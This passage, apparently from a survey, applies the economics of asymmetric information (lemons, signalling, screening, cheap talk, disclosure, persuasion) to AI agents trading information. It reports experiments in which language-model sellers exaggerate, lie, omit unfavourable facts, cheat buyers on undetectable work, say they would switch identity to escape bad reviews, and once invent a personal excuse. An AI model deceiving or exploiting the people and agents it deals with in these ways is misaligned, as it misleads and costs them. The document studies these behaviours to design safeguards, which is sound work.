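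Guarantees, which Akerlof lists among the institutions that counteract hidden quality, are harder to imitate. Suppose a seller charges 45 for a report and promises to pay the buyer 100 if it proves wrong. A good seller is wrong 20% of the time, so it pays out 20 on average and earns 5 after spending 20 on the work. A seller of coin flips is wrong half the time and loses 5 on average. The buyer of a good report pays 45 and gets 30 in value plus an average payout of 20, for a gain of 5. The guarantee also reduces moral hazard, because a competent seller that skips the work loses money too. But somebody has to observe the outcome, and the seller must have the 100, because an anonymous agent with no money can make the same promise at no cost.

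Credentials can also leave good sellers worse off. If 90% of sellers are good, buyers pay up to 27 without any proof, and a good seller earns up to 7. If buyers then start to take a missing credential as a sign that the seller is flipping coins, a good seller has to buy one. If the credential costs it 8, it earns at most 2. Some sellers may avoid this expense. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, extend Spence's model to employers who can partly judge workers directly, and find that some good workers skip the education and go to the best-informed employers.

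### Screening

In screening, the uninformed side moves first by offering a choice that leads the other side to reveal what it knows. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies insurers who cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. An insurer can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. High-risk customers choose full cover because they expect to need it, and low-risk customers accept partial cover to save money.

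A single policy for everyone cannot last in their model, because a rival can offer slightly less cover at a slightly lower price and attract only the low-risk customers. But separating the two groups hurts the low-risk customers, who have to accept partial cover, while the high-risk customers are no better off than if they were the only customers. If there are few high-risk customers, there may be no stable set of policies.

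A buyer of forecasts could similarly offer sellers a choice between a small flat fee and a larger fee with a refund for wrong answers. A seller that expects to be wrong often would take the flat fee. The choice reveals how accurate the seller believes it is, but a language model's belief about its own accuracy may be quite wrong. An overconfident agent would choose the refund contract in good faith, and its owner would discover the overconfidence through the resulting losses.

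Buyers can also screen sellers with questions whose answers they already know. If an AI seller can guess which questions are tests, it can pass cheaply by buying those answers from a better agent. The buyer therefore has to mix the tests in with real work and make the two indistinguishable.

### Agents' advertised capabilities

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this theory to the listings agents use to advertise what they can do. Two common standards for these listings are the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol. A listing describes how to request a service but has no field for how often the result is correct, so an agent that summarises contracts well can publish the same listing as one whose summaries are fluent but wrong.

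Such a listing is cheap talk, meaning a message that is free to send and that nobody can check. Mittal proves that such messages cannot separate good agents from bad ones, since a bad agent would copy any wording that earned more trust. Callers in the model therefore trust all agents equally, so investing in reliability isn't profitable (moral hazard), and good agents that could earn more elsewhere leave (adverse selection).

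Mittal's proposed remedy is a "Trust Layer" that sits on top of the existing protocols and has three parts:

- A description of each skill that gives its measured accuracy, the test behind the figure, the version of the model and an expiry date.
- Screening, either by the caller with questions of known answer or by an outside evaluator who publishes a signed record that others can reproduce.
- Reputation, which resets when the provider changes the underlying model.

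For screening to work, faking competence must cost an agent more than it gains. Let g be the gain from passing as reliable, c_H the cost to a reliable agent of passing the screening, and c the extra cost to an unreliable one. The screening separates the two kinds if c_H ≤ g and c_H + c > g, which is Spence's condition again. In the running example g is 30, so if the screening costs a good seller 4, it must cost a seller of coin flips more than 30.

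Mittal illustrates the proofs with a simulation in which reliable providers are right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Half the providers start out reliable. Without the Trust Layer, that share falls to almost zero within a few rounds. With the Trust Layer and c set to one and a half times g, the share settles at 58%, as the theory predicts. As Mittal raises c past g, the market switches from mostly false claims to almost none.

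The simulation checks the proposal's arithmetic more than it tests the proposal. It contains no language models, and it assumes both the accuracy of each provider and a perfect way of telling whether an answer was correct. Mittal says the sizes of the effects are not evidence about real systems. Anyone running a real market would need to know how much it costs to fake competence, which the simulation also assumes.

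Errors do more harm when agents delegate to one another, because they accumulate. A chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, produces a correct result only about 61% of the time if their errors are independent. Mittal expects the Trust Layer to fail where nobody can check the answers or where sellers can easily change identity, because nothing then penalizes false claims.

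## Misleading a buyer by lying, exaggerating or leaving things out

A seller can tell a buyer more than Mittal's listings do if their interests partly agree, or if the buyer can check what it says. Frechette (2017) sorts models of communication by whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender commits to a rule in advance. The three standard cases allow a seller different things:

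| Model | Can the seller lie? | Can it withhold what it knows? | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Yes | Yes | What to say, once it knows the facts |
| Disclosure | No | Yes | Which facts to show, once it knows them |
| Persuasion | No | No | What to measure, before it knows the result |

A forecaster that tells a buyer "90%" without supporting evidence is engaging in cheap talk. If it has a tamper-proof log of its past forecasts, it can choose to disclose or withhold it. If it designs a benchmark and commits to publishing the result whatever it is, it is engaging in Bayesian persuasion.

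### Cheap talk when interests partly agree

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased advisor can still be informative, but only in a coarse way. Suppose a buyer has to decide how much computing capacity to reserve for tomorrow, on a scale from 0 to 1. An advisor knows the true need ω, which is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The buyer wants to reserve exactly ω. The advisor earns a commission and wants the buyer to reserve a little more, ω + b. If the buyer reserves a, their losses are

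buyer: (a − ω)²  advisor: (a − ω − b)².

Suppose b is 0.1. If the buyer believed every number it heard, an advisor that saw 0.5 would say 0.6. A buyer that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the advisor would say 0.7, and so on. The buyer therefore cannot rely on exact numbers.

It can rely on two vague words. Suppose the advisor says "low" if the need is below some cut-off t and "high" if it is above. The buyer then reserves the middle of the range, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2. The advisor has no reason to lie if, when the need is exactly t, it likes both responses equally. Its ideal, t + b, must then lie halfway between them:

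t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

At a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the buyer reserves either 0.15 or 0.65. An advisor that sees 0.3 wants the buyer to reserve 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. At a bias of 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero, which leaves no "low" range, so the advisor can convey nothing.

With a smaller bias, the advisor can credibly use more words. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas. If the bias is b, each word's range must be 4b longer than the one below it, and N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At a bias of 0.1, this expression equals 1.2 for three ranges, so at most two fit. At a bias of 0.01, up to seven fit. These are best cases, because there is always another outcome in which the buyer ignores the advisor and the advisor, knowing this, talks at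 random.

The vagueness hurts both the buyer and the advisor. With two words, the buyer's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice and zero with the exact truth. The advisor's average loss is the buyer's plus b², or about 0.041. If the buyer could trust the advisor to report exactly, the advisor would lose only 0.01. A biased advisor would therefore pay something to make its reports checkable.

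### Why checkable facts tend to come out

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as much or as little as it likes about the number in a box, but it cannot lie. If it says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If it says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller does best to state the exact number.

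The same reasoning applies to the market in the last section, where signals were worth anything from 0 to 30 and trade shrank to nothing. Suppose each seller can prove its accuracy at no cost. Buyers start by offering 15 to a seller that stays silent, so every seller whose signal is worth more than 15 shows its proof. The remaining signals are then worth 7.50 on average, so sellers whose signals are worth more than that show their proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only sellers of worthless signals stay silent. Sellers of good signals would then stay in the market and sell them for what they are worth.

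*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves that a seller with many pieces of data is paid exactly what its product is worth if buyers understand sellers' motives. A seller can always get that price by showing everything, so no seller accepts less. These buyers pay the right amount on average, so if no seller is underpaid, none can be overpaid.

Sellers of data often fail to meet the premises, one of which is that the buyer can check the facts. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An accuracy figure from a seller's private tests is closer to the doctor's claim.

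*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure is possible if and only if, for every seller, the proof costs no more than the information is worth. Suppose that proving accuracy costs 3 in the market above. Sellers whose signals are worth less than 6 now stay silent, and buyers pay them the average value of those signals, 3. A seller that charges one cent per answer can recover the cost of an audit only if the audit covers a great many answers.

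The buyer must also be able to tell whether the seller is withholding information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If only half the sellers have tested their forecasters, and buyers cannot tell which half, a silent seller may have a bad result or no result. Buyers then pay a silent seller about 12.40, so every seller whose test came out below that stays silent, and even one that knows its signal is worthless gets about 12.40 for it.

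Finally, the buyer needs time to take in the facts. When a buyer can absorb only a few of the seller's many pieces of data, Milgrom finds an outcome in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown, so it isn't fooled, but it learns less than it would from the full record. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) cites a result by Gao that, when the buyer doesn't know how many signals the seller has, one of the best outcomes for the buyer is for the seller to show only its most favourable signal. This again depends on the buyer knowing that sellers behave this way.

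### Choosing what to measure

A seller that can neither lie nor hide results can still influence the buyer through its choice of test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge therefore always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation reveals the truth.

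The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

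The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Without it, the judge could acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With it, the judge acquits 40% of defendants, all correctly, and convicts 60%, half of them correctly, so the judge is still right 70% of the time. A data seller could do the same with a benchmark that every sound dataset passes and three in seven flawed ones pass. The published results would be true, and the seller would make more sales without improving the buyer's decisions.

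Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot conceal or distort the result once it is known. This is a strong assumption when the seller runs its own tests. Suppose the benchmark gives different results from run to run, and the seller secretly runs it twice and publishes a pass if either run produces one. A flawed dataset then passes 67% of the time instead of 43%. A buyer that trusts the pass makes the right choice only 53% of the time, which is worse than if it had ignored the benchmark and never bought. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this kind of seller, which runs one public experiment and then others in secret. The buyer sees only the outcomes the seller chooses to show and cannot tell how many experiments it ran.

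Publicly registering each test before running it would help. Kamenica (2019) notes that full commitment produces the same outcomes as letting the sender (here, the seller) publicly choose how much to learn and then decide which verifiable facts to reveal. This is due to unravelling, in which buyers who know how much the seller has learned treat silence as bad news. The seller can then choose only what to learn.

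### Leaving out the context

A seller can also profit from leaving things out when the buyer wants an accurate probability instead of a profitable bet. In the earlier example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a claim raises the probability of an event from 10% to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%.

Suppose the buyer's payoff is the log score, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the probability the buyer reports. The buyer judges a piece of information by how much it expects its score to rise, given what it now believes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh print only the term for the event happening, but the expected gain needs both terms:

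- Claim alone: 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.555 − 0.243 ≈ 0.31.
- Claim with context: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.04.

Amounts are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. When the price follows the buyer's valuation, a seller earns seven times as much by leaving out the context, even though the buyer has read all the text it is paying for.

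The buyer is worse off than if it had bought nothing. The true chance, given everything the seller knows, is 20%, so moving the buyer's estimate from 10% to 40% changes its expected score by 0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9), or about −0.05.

A sceptical buyer could protect itself if it knew that the seller had the second fact. In the full example, that fact could either raise the probability to 50% or lower it to 20%, and after the claim the rise is twice as likely as the drop. A seller with the favourable version would have shown it, because the buyer's expected gain would then have been 0.51. If the seller shows nothing, the buyer can therefore infer that the probability is 20%. But a buyer that has never heard of the second fact cannot notice that it is missing.

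### Recursive inspection

In the Information Bazaar, an agent inspects offers on its principal's behalf, but the agent can lack context as well. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let it go back to the market for help with its own choice:

1. The principal posts a decision, and sellers offer information that bears on it.
2. An agent inspects the offers. Before choosing, it posts its own choice as a new question, and sellers can respond with, for example, a fact-check of one of the offers.
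3. Another agent inspects those responses and may ask the market for help in turn, down to a fixed depth.
4. The deepest agent buys first. Each agent above it then chooses, using everything the deeper agents bought. The deeper offers that nobody bought are forgotten.
5. The principal makes the original decision with all the purchased information.

In the example, a rival that knows the missing context can now offer it while the agent is considering the claim. If a buyer believed the claim, the context would improve the buyer's score by about 0.09, so the rival has something worth selling.

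A simpler version would use each purchase only for the choice directly above it. The paper shows why this fails, using the example of a choice between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are best, rice is somewhat unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. Sellers first offer two facts, "legumes are toxic" and "rice is unhealthy". To help the agent choose between those, a seller offers a third, "boiling removes the toxins". In the simpler version, the third fact is no longer available when the principal chooses a meal. The agent can do no better than pass on only the warning about legumes, so the principal eats rice. In the recursive version, the principal also learns about boiling and eats the boiled legumes.

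The recursive protocol does not let a buyer base a decision on information offered to help with it unless the buyer pays for that information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before knowing what sellers will offer, a buyer expects to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other with the same rule.

The theorem does not guarantee that the purchases will look wise in hindsight, when the principal can see that it would have been cheaper to buy only the fact it needed and skip the ones that helped to choose it. The theorem also assumes a buyer that updates its beliefs perfectly, and it counts the price of information but not the computing needed to inspect it. More importantly, it shows how a buyer should choose among the sellers' offers, but not that anyone will supply the missing context. The paper describes a working server for such a market but no trial with competing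 sellers.

A correct claim can also lose if defending it costs too much. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this for a related rule, intended for training AI models, that rewards each contribution by how much it improved the decision, judged once all contributions are in. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one. A true claim points to the right choice, a misleading rebuttal that costs little to make points back to the wrong one, and the evidence that answers the rebuttal costs 100. Nobody will give up 100 to gain 1, so the rebuttal would stand, and the contributor doesn't make the true claim.

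### How honest language models are in these situations

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as the advisor in the cheap-talk game, collecting 39,569 messages. Each model was given the true state, its own bias and the payoffs, and sent a short message. The biases ranged from 0 to 0.12. The models reported the state exactly when they had no bias, and typically reported the state plus the bias when they had one. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

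These messages were far more informative than the theory allows. At a bias of 0.12, an advisor should be able to convey only whether the state is above or below 0.26. On a scale where 1 means the message reveals everything, such an advisor would score 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding Llama 3.3, which often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

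It would be generous to call this honesty, because the models gave up nothing by being precise. A buyer that knows the bias can subtract it. The receiver in the experiment did this because it was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' messages, and sending it the theory's vague messages would have left the advisor worse off. A buyer that took the number at face value would have done exactly what the advisor wanted. In a real market, a buyer may not know that its advisor earns a commission, let alone how large it is.

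The models' precision was partly habit. Once the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory allows, the four reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have been recalling a textbook formula. When the researchers gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly gave the correct division anyway, in 9% to 35% of messages.

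Models can also have a bias that nobody gave them. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. When asked to argue a particular side, the models did so at nearly full strength and with almost no trace of their own view, but they steered their advice towards that view when a user who leaned one way asked for help deciding. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote a flawless case for a programming technology called GraphQL on request, but argued for its rival, REST, when a user who leaned towards GraphQL wanted advice. A buyer that tests an advisor by asking it to argue both sides would not discover this bias, and so could not correct for it.

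Unlike an advisor with one number to report, a seller usually knows many facts and can leave some out. The buyer can check only some of them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most theory covers only the extremes, where sellers can either withhold facts but not lie, or lie without penalty. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk for the cases in between. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and its score drops slightly for each one it states. A receiver can check a few of the claims before estimating all the facts, and the sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie. Five models played both roles. The scenarios involved job applicants, insurance claims and used cars, so the game tests communication about people and goods, not the sale of information.

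To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues replayed the game under two other sets of rules, using only one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated much more, and the receiver's estimates were the least accurate. The estimates were the most accurate when the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned. Under those rules, the sender almost stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead.

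Other senders also preferred omission. GPT-4.1 mini told no lies in the main tournament but left out more than half of what it knew, weighted by importance. Kimi K2 Thinking, by contrast, lied often, which worked well with 12 facts but less well with 24, when receivers caught it more often. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining over goods, GPT-5.2 judged the conversations and found that agents with private information rarely told outright lies but consistently misled the other side or withheld useful facts. A second judge, GLM 5.2, counted more outright lies, so the split between lying and misleading depends partly on the judge. Seller agents in *Toolflation* (2026), which were told only to compete, overstated what their tools delivered.

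Unravelling requires buyers to assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, and the MixTalk receivers did not consistently do so. In the games with 24 facts, every sender left out at least half of them by weight, yet Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini assumed the missing values were close to average. This was partly reasonable, since a sender might have stayed silent to save the cost of a claim. But it also meant that a sender with bad news could often pass for average by saying nothing.

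Mahmud and colleagues improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results by telling it how often the tournament's most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and advising it to limit its own checks accordingly. In the larger games, its spending on checks fell by up to 19% with no loss of accuracy, and its overall payoff rose by 6.5%.

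## How AI sellers and buyers behave in market experiments

Four lines of work published in 2026 put language models into markets where they have to find a trading partner or close a sale. The agents in MixTalk exchanged claims without having to do either. Agents buy information in only one of the four, the Agent Money Benchmark. The others concern expert services, simulated products and people's second-hand belongings, so their findings apply to data and forecasts only where the incentives are similar.

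### Selling a service the buyer cannot judge

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* reports simulations of a credence-goods market in which GPT-5.1 plays both sellers and buyers. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap fix costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a full fix costs 6 and solves both. A buyer pays whether or not the seller solves its problem, gains 10 if the problem is solved, and can instead stay out of the market for a sure 1.60. The sellers' choice is much like a research agent's choice between a quick lookup and a long investigation, though the prompts referred only to "Player A" and "Player B".

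Each seller posts two prices, one for each fix. With no further rules, a seller can do the cheap fix and charge for the full one. A buyer that expects this and pays the higher price P gains ½ × 10 − P on average. Prices are whole numbers, so this beats 1.60 only if P is 3 or less. In theory, competition brings the higher price down to 3, sellers leave every big problem unsolved, and the eight agents earn 12 a round in total, compared with 24 if sellers worked honestly.

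Two rules should help. Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which fix the seller did, and the seller has to charge the matching price. Verifiability keeps the seller honest only if the seller makes the same profit on either fix, as it does at prices of 3 and 7. At prices of 4 and 7, the seller makes 2 on the cheap fix and 1 on the full fix, so it always does the cheap one. A buyer that works this out expects to gain only 5 − 4 = 1 and stays away.

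GPT-5.1 buyers did not work this out. In one-off markets with verifiable work, sellers without a stated objective charged about 4 and 7 on average, and every buyer bought. Sellers whose prompt told them to maximise their own payoff charged about 5 and 9, which gives equal margins, and no buyer bought. The buyers seem to have decided based on how high the prices were. Not buying did them no harm, since those sellers mostly intended to cheat.

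Without either rule, most one-off markets collapsed. Buyers came only to sellers whose prompt told them to maximise the two sides' total payoff, and those sellers charged so little that they lost money. With liability, every buyer came, whatever the sellers' objective.

In a longer version, the agents traded for 16 rounds. Sellers cut their prices, and most buyers soon entered the market. The table shows how often sellers provided only the cheap fix when the buyer had a big problem, both for the agents and for people who played the same game in a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. "Reputation" here means only that a buyer can recognise a seller it has dealt with before.

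| Sellers | No reputation, work not verifiable | Reputation only | Verifiable work only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Human sellers cheated less when buyers could recognise them or see their work. Neither condition had much effect on GPT-5.1, which mostly acted according to its objective. Averaged over the four sets of rules, markets with selfish sellers achieved 31% of the possible gain over everyone staying out of the market. Markets with fair sellers achieved 83%, and those with sellers that maximised the total payoff achieved 88%.

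Adding a sentence about fairness to the seller's prompt is an easy safeguard, but the seller's principal writes the prompt and may prefer a different instruction. When buyers could neither recognise sellers nor see their work, selfish sellers earned 1.31 a round, while fair ones roughly broke even. When buyers could verify the work, fair sellers earned 0.85 a round and selfish ones 0.54. This is encouraging, but all four sellers in a market always had the same objective, so the experiments did not test a lone selfish seller among fair ones, which might earn more than any of them.

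The simulations are a less reliable guide to how reputation affects total income. Over 16 rounds without verifiable work, sellers with no stated objective earned $322 with reputation (about $20 a round) and $234 without it (about $15 a round). Selfish sellers earned about $10 a round with reputation and $15 without. If sellers leave nearly every big problem unsolved, income depends almost entirely on how many buyers take part and how many of them happen to have small problems. If big and small problems were equally likely, income should be about $12 a round. The markets with no stated objective seem to have had an unusual number of small problems. Sellers there faced at least one big problem in 1,464 of 1,920 cases, compared with about 1,800 expected at even odds. The differences in income may therefore be due more to the random mix of problems than to reputation.

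GPT-5.1 buyers also tended to choose the same seller. A seller with any customers typically had about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment. In most set-ups, the GPT-5.1 buyers also paid lower prices than the human buyers did. A seller whose careful work costs more would struggle to win such buyers.

### When the buyer finds out after paying

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online product marketplace. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the older model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each set-up five times. Each seller privately chose the true quality of its products and the quality it advertised. Buyers saw the true quality immediately after paying, so the products were experience goods.

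The platform fixed the prices. A good product costs 4 to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A poor one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. Each side gains 4 from an honest sale of a good product. A seller that advertises a poor product as good earns 6, and the buyer loses 4.

When ratings were the only check on them, sellers passed off a poor product as good in about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13%. In a second set-up, sellers could also back the claim that a product was good with a deposit of 8, called a warrant. A buyer could challenge the claim for a fee of 1 and collect the deposit if the claim was false. Deceptive sales fell to 14 of 462, or 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

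If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller that warrants a poor product as good earns 6 − 8p on average. It would earn 4 by being honest, so lying is less profitable when p is above one quarter. A buyer that has just received a poor product gains a net 7 by challenging, so it should nearly always do so.

The low rate of deception under ratings alone is harder to explain. Every listed product was sold, whatever the seller's rating, so a bad rating carried no penalty. With its budget each round, a seller could have earned 54 by making nine poor products and advertising them as good, compared with 16 from four good products advertised honestly. The sellers may have been honest by habit, or they may have believed their instructions, which suggested that a higher rating could attract more buyers. Because every listed product was sold, the rise in sales under warrants must have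 come from sellers listing more products, though Lei and colleagues attribute it to buyers' confidence.

In the ratings-only market, sellers' written reasoning turned more towards deception in the last three rounds, but it stayed steady when warrants were available. In separate interviews, every seller said it would sell low quality in a hypothetical final round after which its reputation would disappear, and 63% said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit weaknesses in ratings without being told to. No prompt told them to deceive, but the prompt made profit their sole objective and stated what a false claim would earn, and the interviews offered one dishonest and one honest option.

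The researchers also put sellers under financial pressure by posting messages in a chat that only sellers could read. Under ratings alone, sellers made 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run, far fewer than the 46 in the market without a chat. With warrants, they made none after a message about rising platform fees, one after a message about debts, and eight after a message about a price war, which was close to the ten under ratings alone. The researchers introduced the chat and the messages together, so it isn't clear which made sellers more honest.

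A warrant works here because one look at the product proves whether the claim was true. No one can check a forecast this way, so an honest forecaster would sometimes lose its deposit and have to charge more, as with the guarantee on the 80% signal.

### Buying data with real money

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave agents wallets and had them buy data with real money through x402. They tested 12 configurations, each a model with particular settings, on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 financial research questions with live data. In a typical payment task, a client asks for the combined market value of several companies and sets a data budget of a few cents. The agent chooses sellers, buys share prices and company filings, and submits an answer with an expense report.

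In 26 of the payment tasks, the main challenge was a dishonest seller. The other 54 mostly tested calculation and budgeting.

| Model | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Other payment tasks passed (of 54) | Research score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 53 | 69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 52 | 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 | 54 | 74 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25 | 54 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 53 | 65 |
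| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 52 | 63 |
| Beam 1.0 | 16 | 45 | 42 |
| GLM 5.3 | 12 | 48 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 44 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 34 | 42 |

Nine of the 12 fell for a trap at least once. How well they handled ordinary purchases did not reliably predict which ones would. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, passed 51 of the 54 non-adversarial tasks but only seven of the adversarial ones.

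Two traps accounted for 112 of the 141 successful scams. In one, the seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, and agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. In the other, the seller quoted more than its listed price, and agents paid in 60 of 343 encounters. An agent can catch both by checking its receipts and the price list. Chen and colleagues recommend these checks, which an ordinary program could run before every payment.

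In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent when a seller asked them to pay again for a filing. Sonnet paid another tenth of a cent. Opus refused and bought the filing from a different seller for one cent. Opus passed the task and Sonnet failed it, although Sonnet spent less in total. Across the benchmark, Sonnet paid again in all nine such encounters and Opus in none. A seller that learned this could keep asking Sonnet to pay again, though a principal who cared only about this one bill might still prefer Sonnet's choice.

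Few of the traps involved the content of the data. The closest were deliveries that did not match the order, and one of these was the only trap that either Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon fell for. An agent can detect such a mismatch by comparing the delivery with its request. In none of the traps that Chen and colleagues describe does a seller deliver the right kind of report with a deliberately false number in it.

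The research questions had no planted deception, but the same data was worth much more to some buyers than to others. GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid three-quarters of a cent for the same hourly price data, but GLM scored 87 out of 100 and Luna scored zero. Another question asked why the odds of an interest-rate cut had jumped on the prediction market Polymarket. GPT-6 Astra spent 1.2 cents, found that the move was actually in the odds of a rate rise, and scored 72. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent almost twice as much, did not check the market for the meeting in question, and scored zero.

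Computing cost more than data for every model. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best research score, spent an average of 0.7 cents per question on data and $2.20 on computing. Using even a small part of that computing to scrutinise a purchase would cost more than the data. Scrutiny is therefore worth its cost when a bad report could lead to an expensive decision, but not when the buyer risks only the one cent it paid for the report.

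Chen and colleagues also estimate that between $21 and $71 of every $100 goes to waste, depending on the model, though sellers did not steal these amounts. If an agent made even one duplicate payment of a tenth of a cent in a payment task, the estimate counts the task's whole cost, including computing, as waste. For research tasks, it counts the cost as waste in proportion to the marks the answer missed. All but about $1.40 of Fable 5.2's $21 comes from missed marks.

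Each configuration attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models tested, graded the research answers first, but the researchers then reviewed every score by hand. The researchers work for BlockRun, which also operates the gateway that connected the benchmark to the models.

### Whether principals notice a weaker agent

A principal can replace a weak agent that overpays, but only if the principal notices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) looked at this in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents with $100 each then bargained on their behalf without consulting them. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had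 a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one all-Opus run counted, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

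Participants saw the results of all four runs and rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

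The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only 28 people. A split of 17 to 11 is compatible with no preference, but also with about three-quarters of people preferring the stronger agent. The fairness average could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Someone selling things they no longer want may also not care about $2.50. A principal whose agent buys thousands of forecasts would care about the total, but would have even less information for judging its agent, because it wouldn't normally see what another agent would have bought.

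Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to their prices or their chance of a sale. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. One sentence decided whether sellers cheated in the credence-goods simulations, but those sentences set the sellers' goal, while an instruction to haggle hard only changes how agents pursue it.

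An agent may also know little about its principal. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented. A principal who is unhappy with a purchase may therefore find it hard to tell whether the agent was weak or poorly briefed.

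Agents can also say false things that gain them nothing. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for a late reply and said it had been moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. A buyer that looks for lies only where the seller would profit would miss false statements like this one.

### Whether capability favours buyers or sellers

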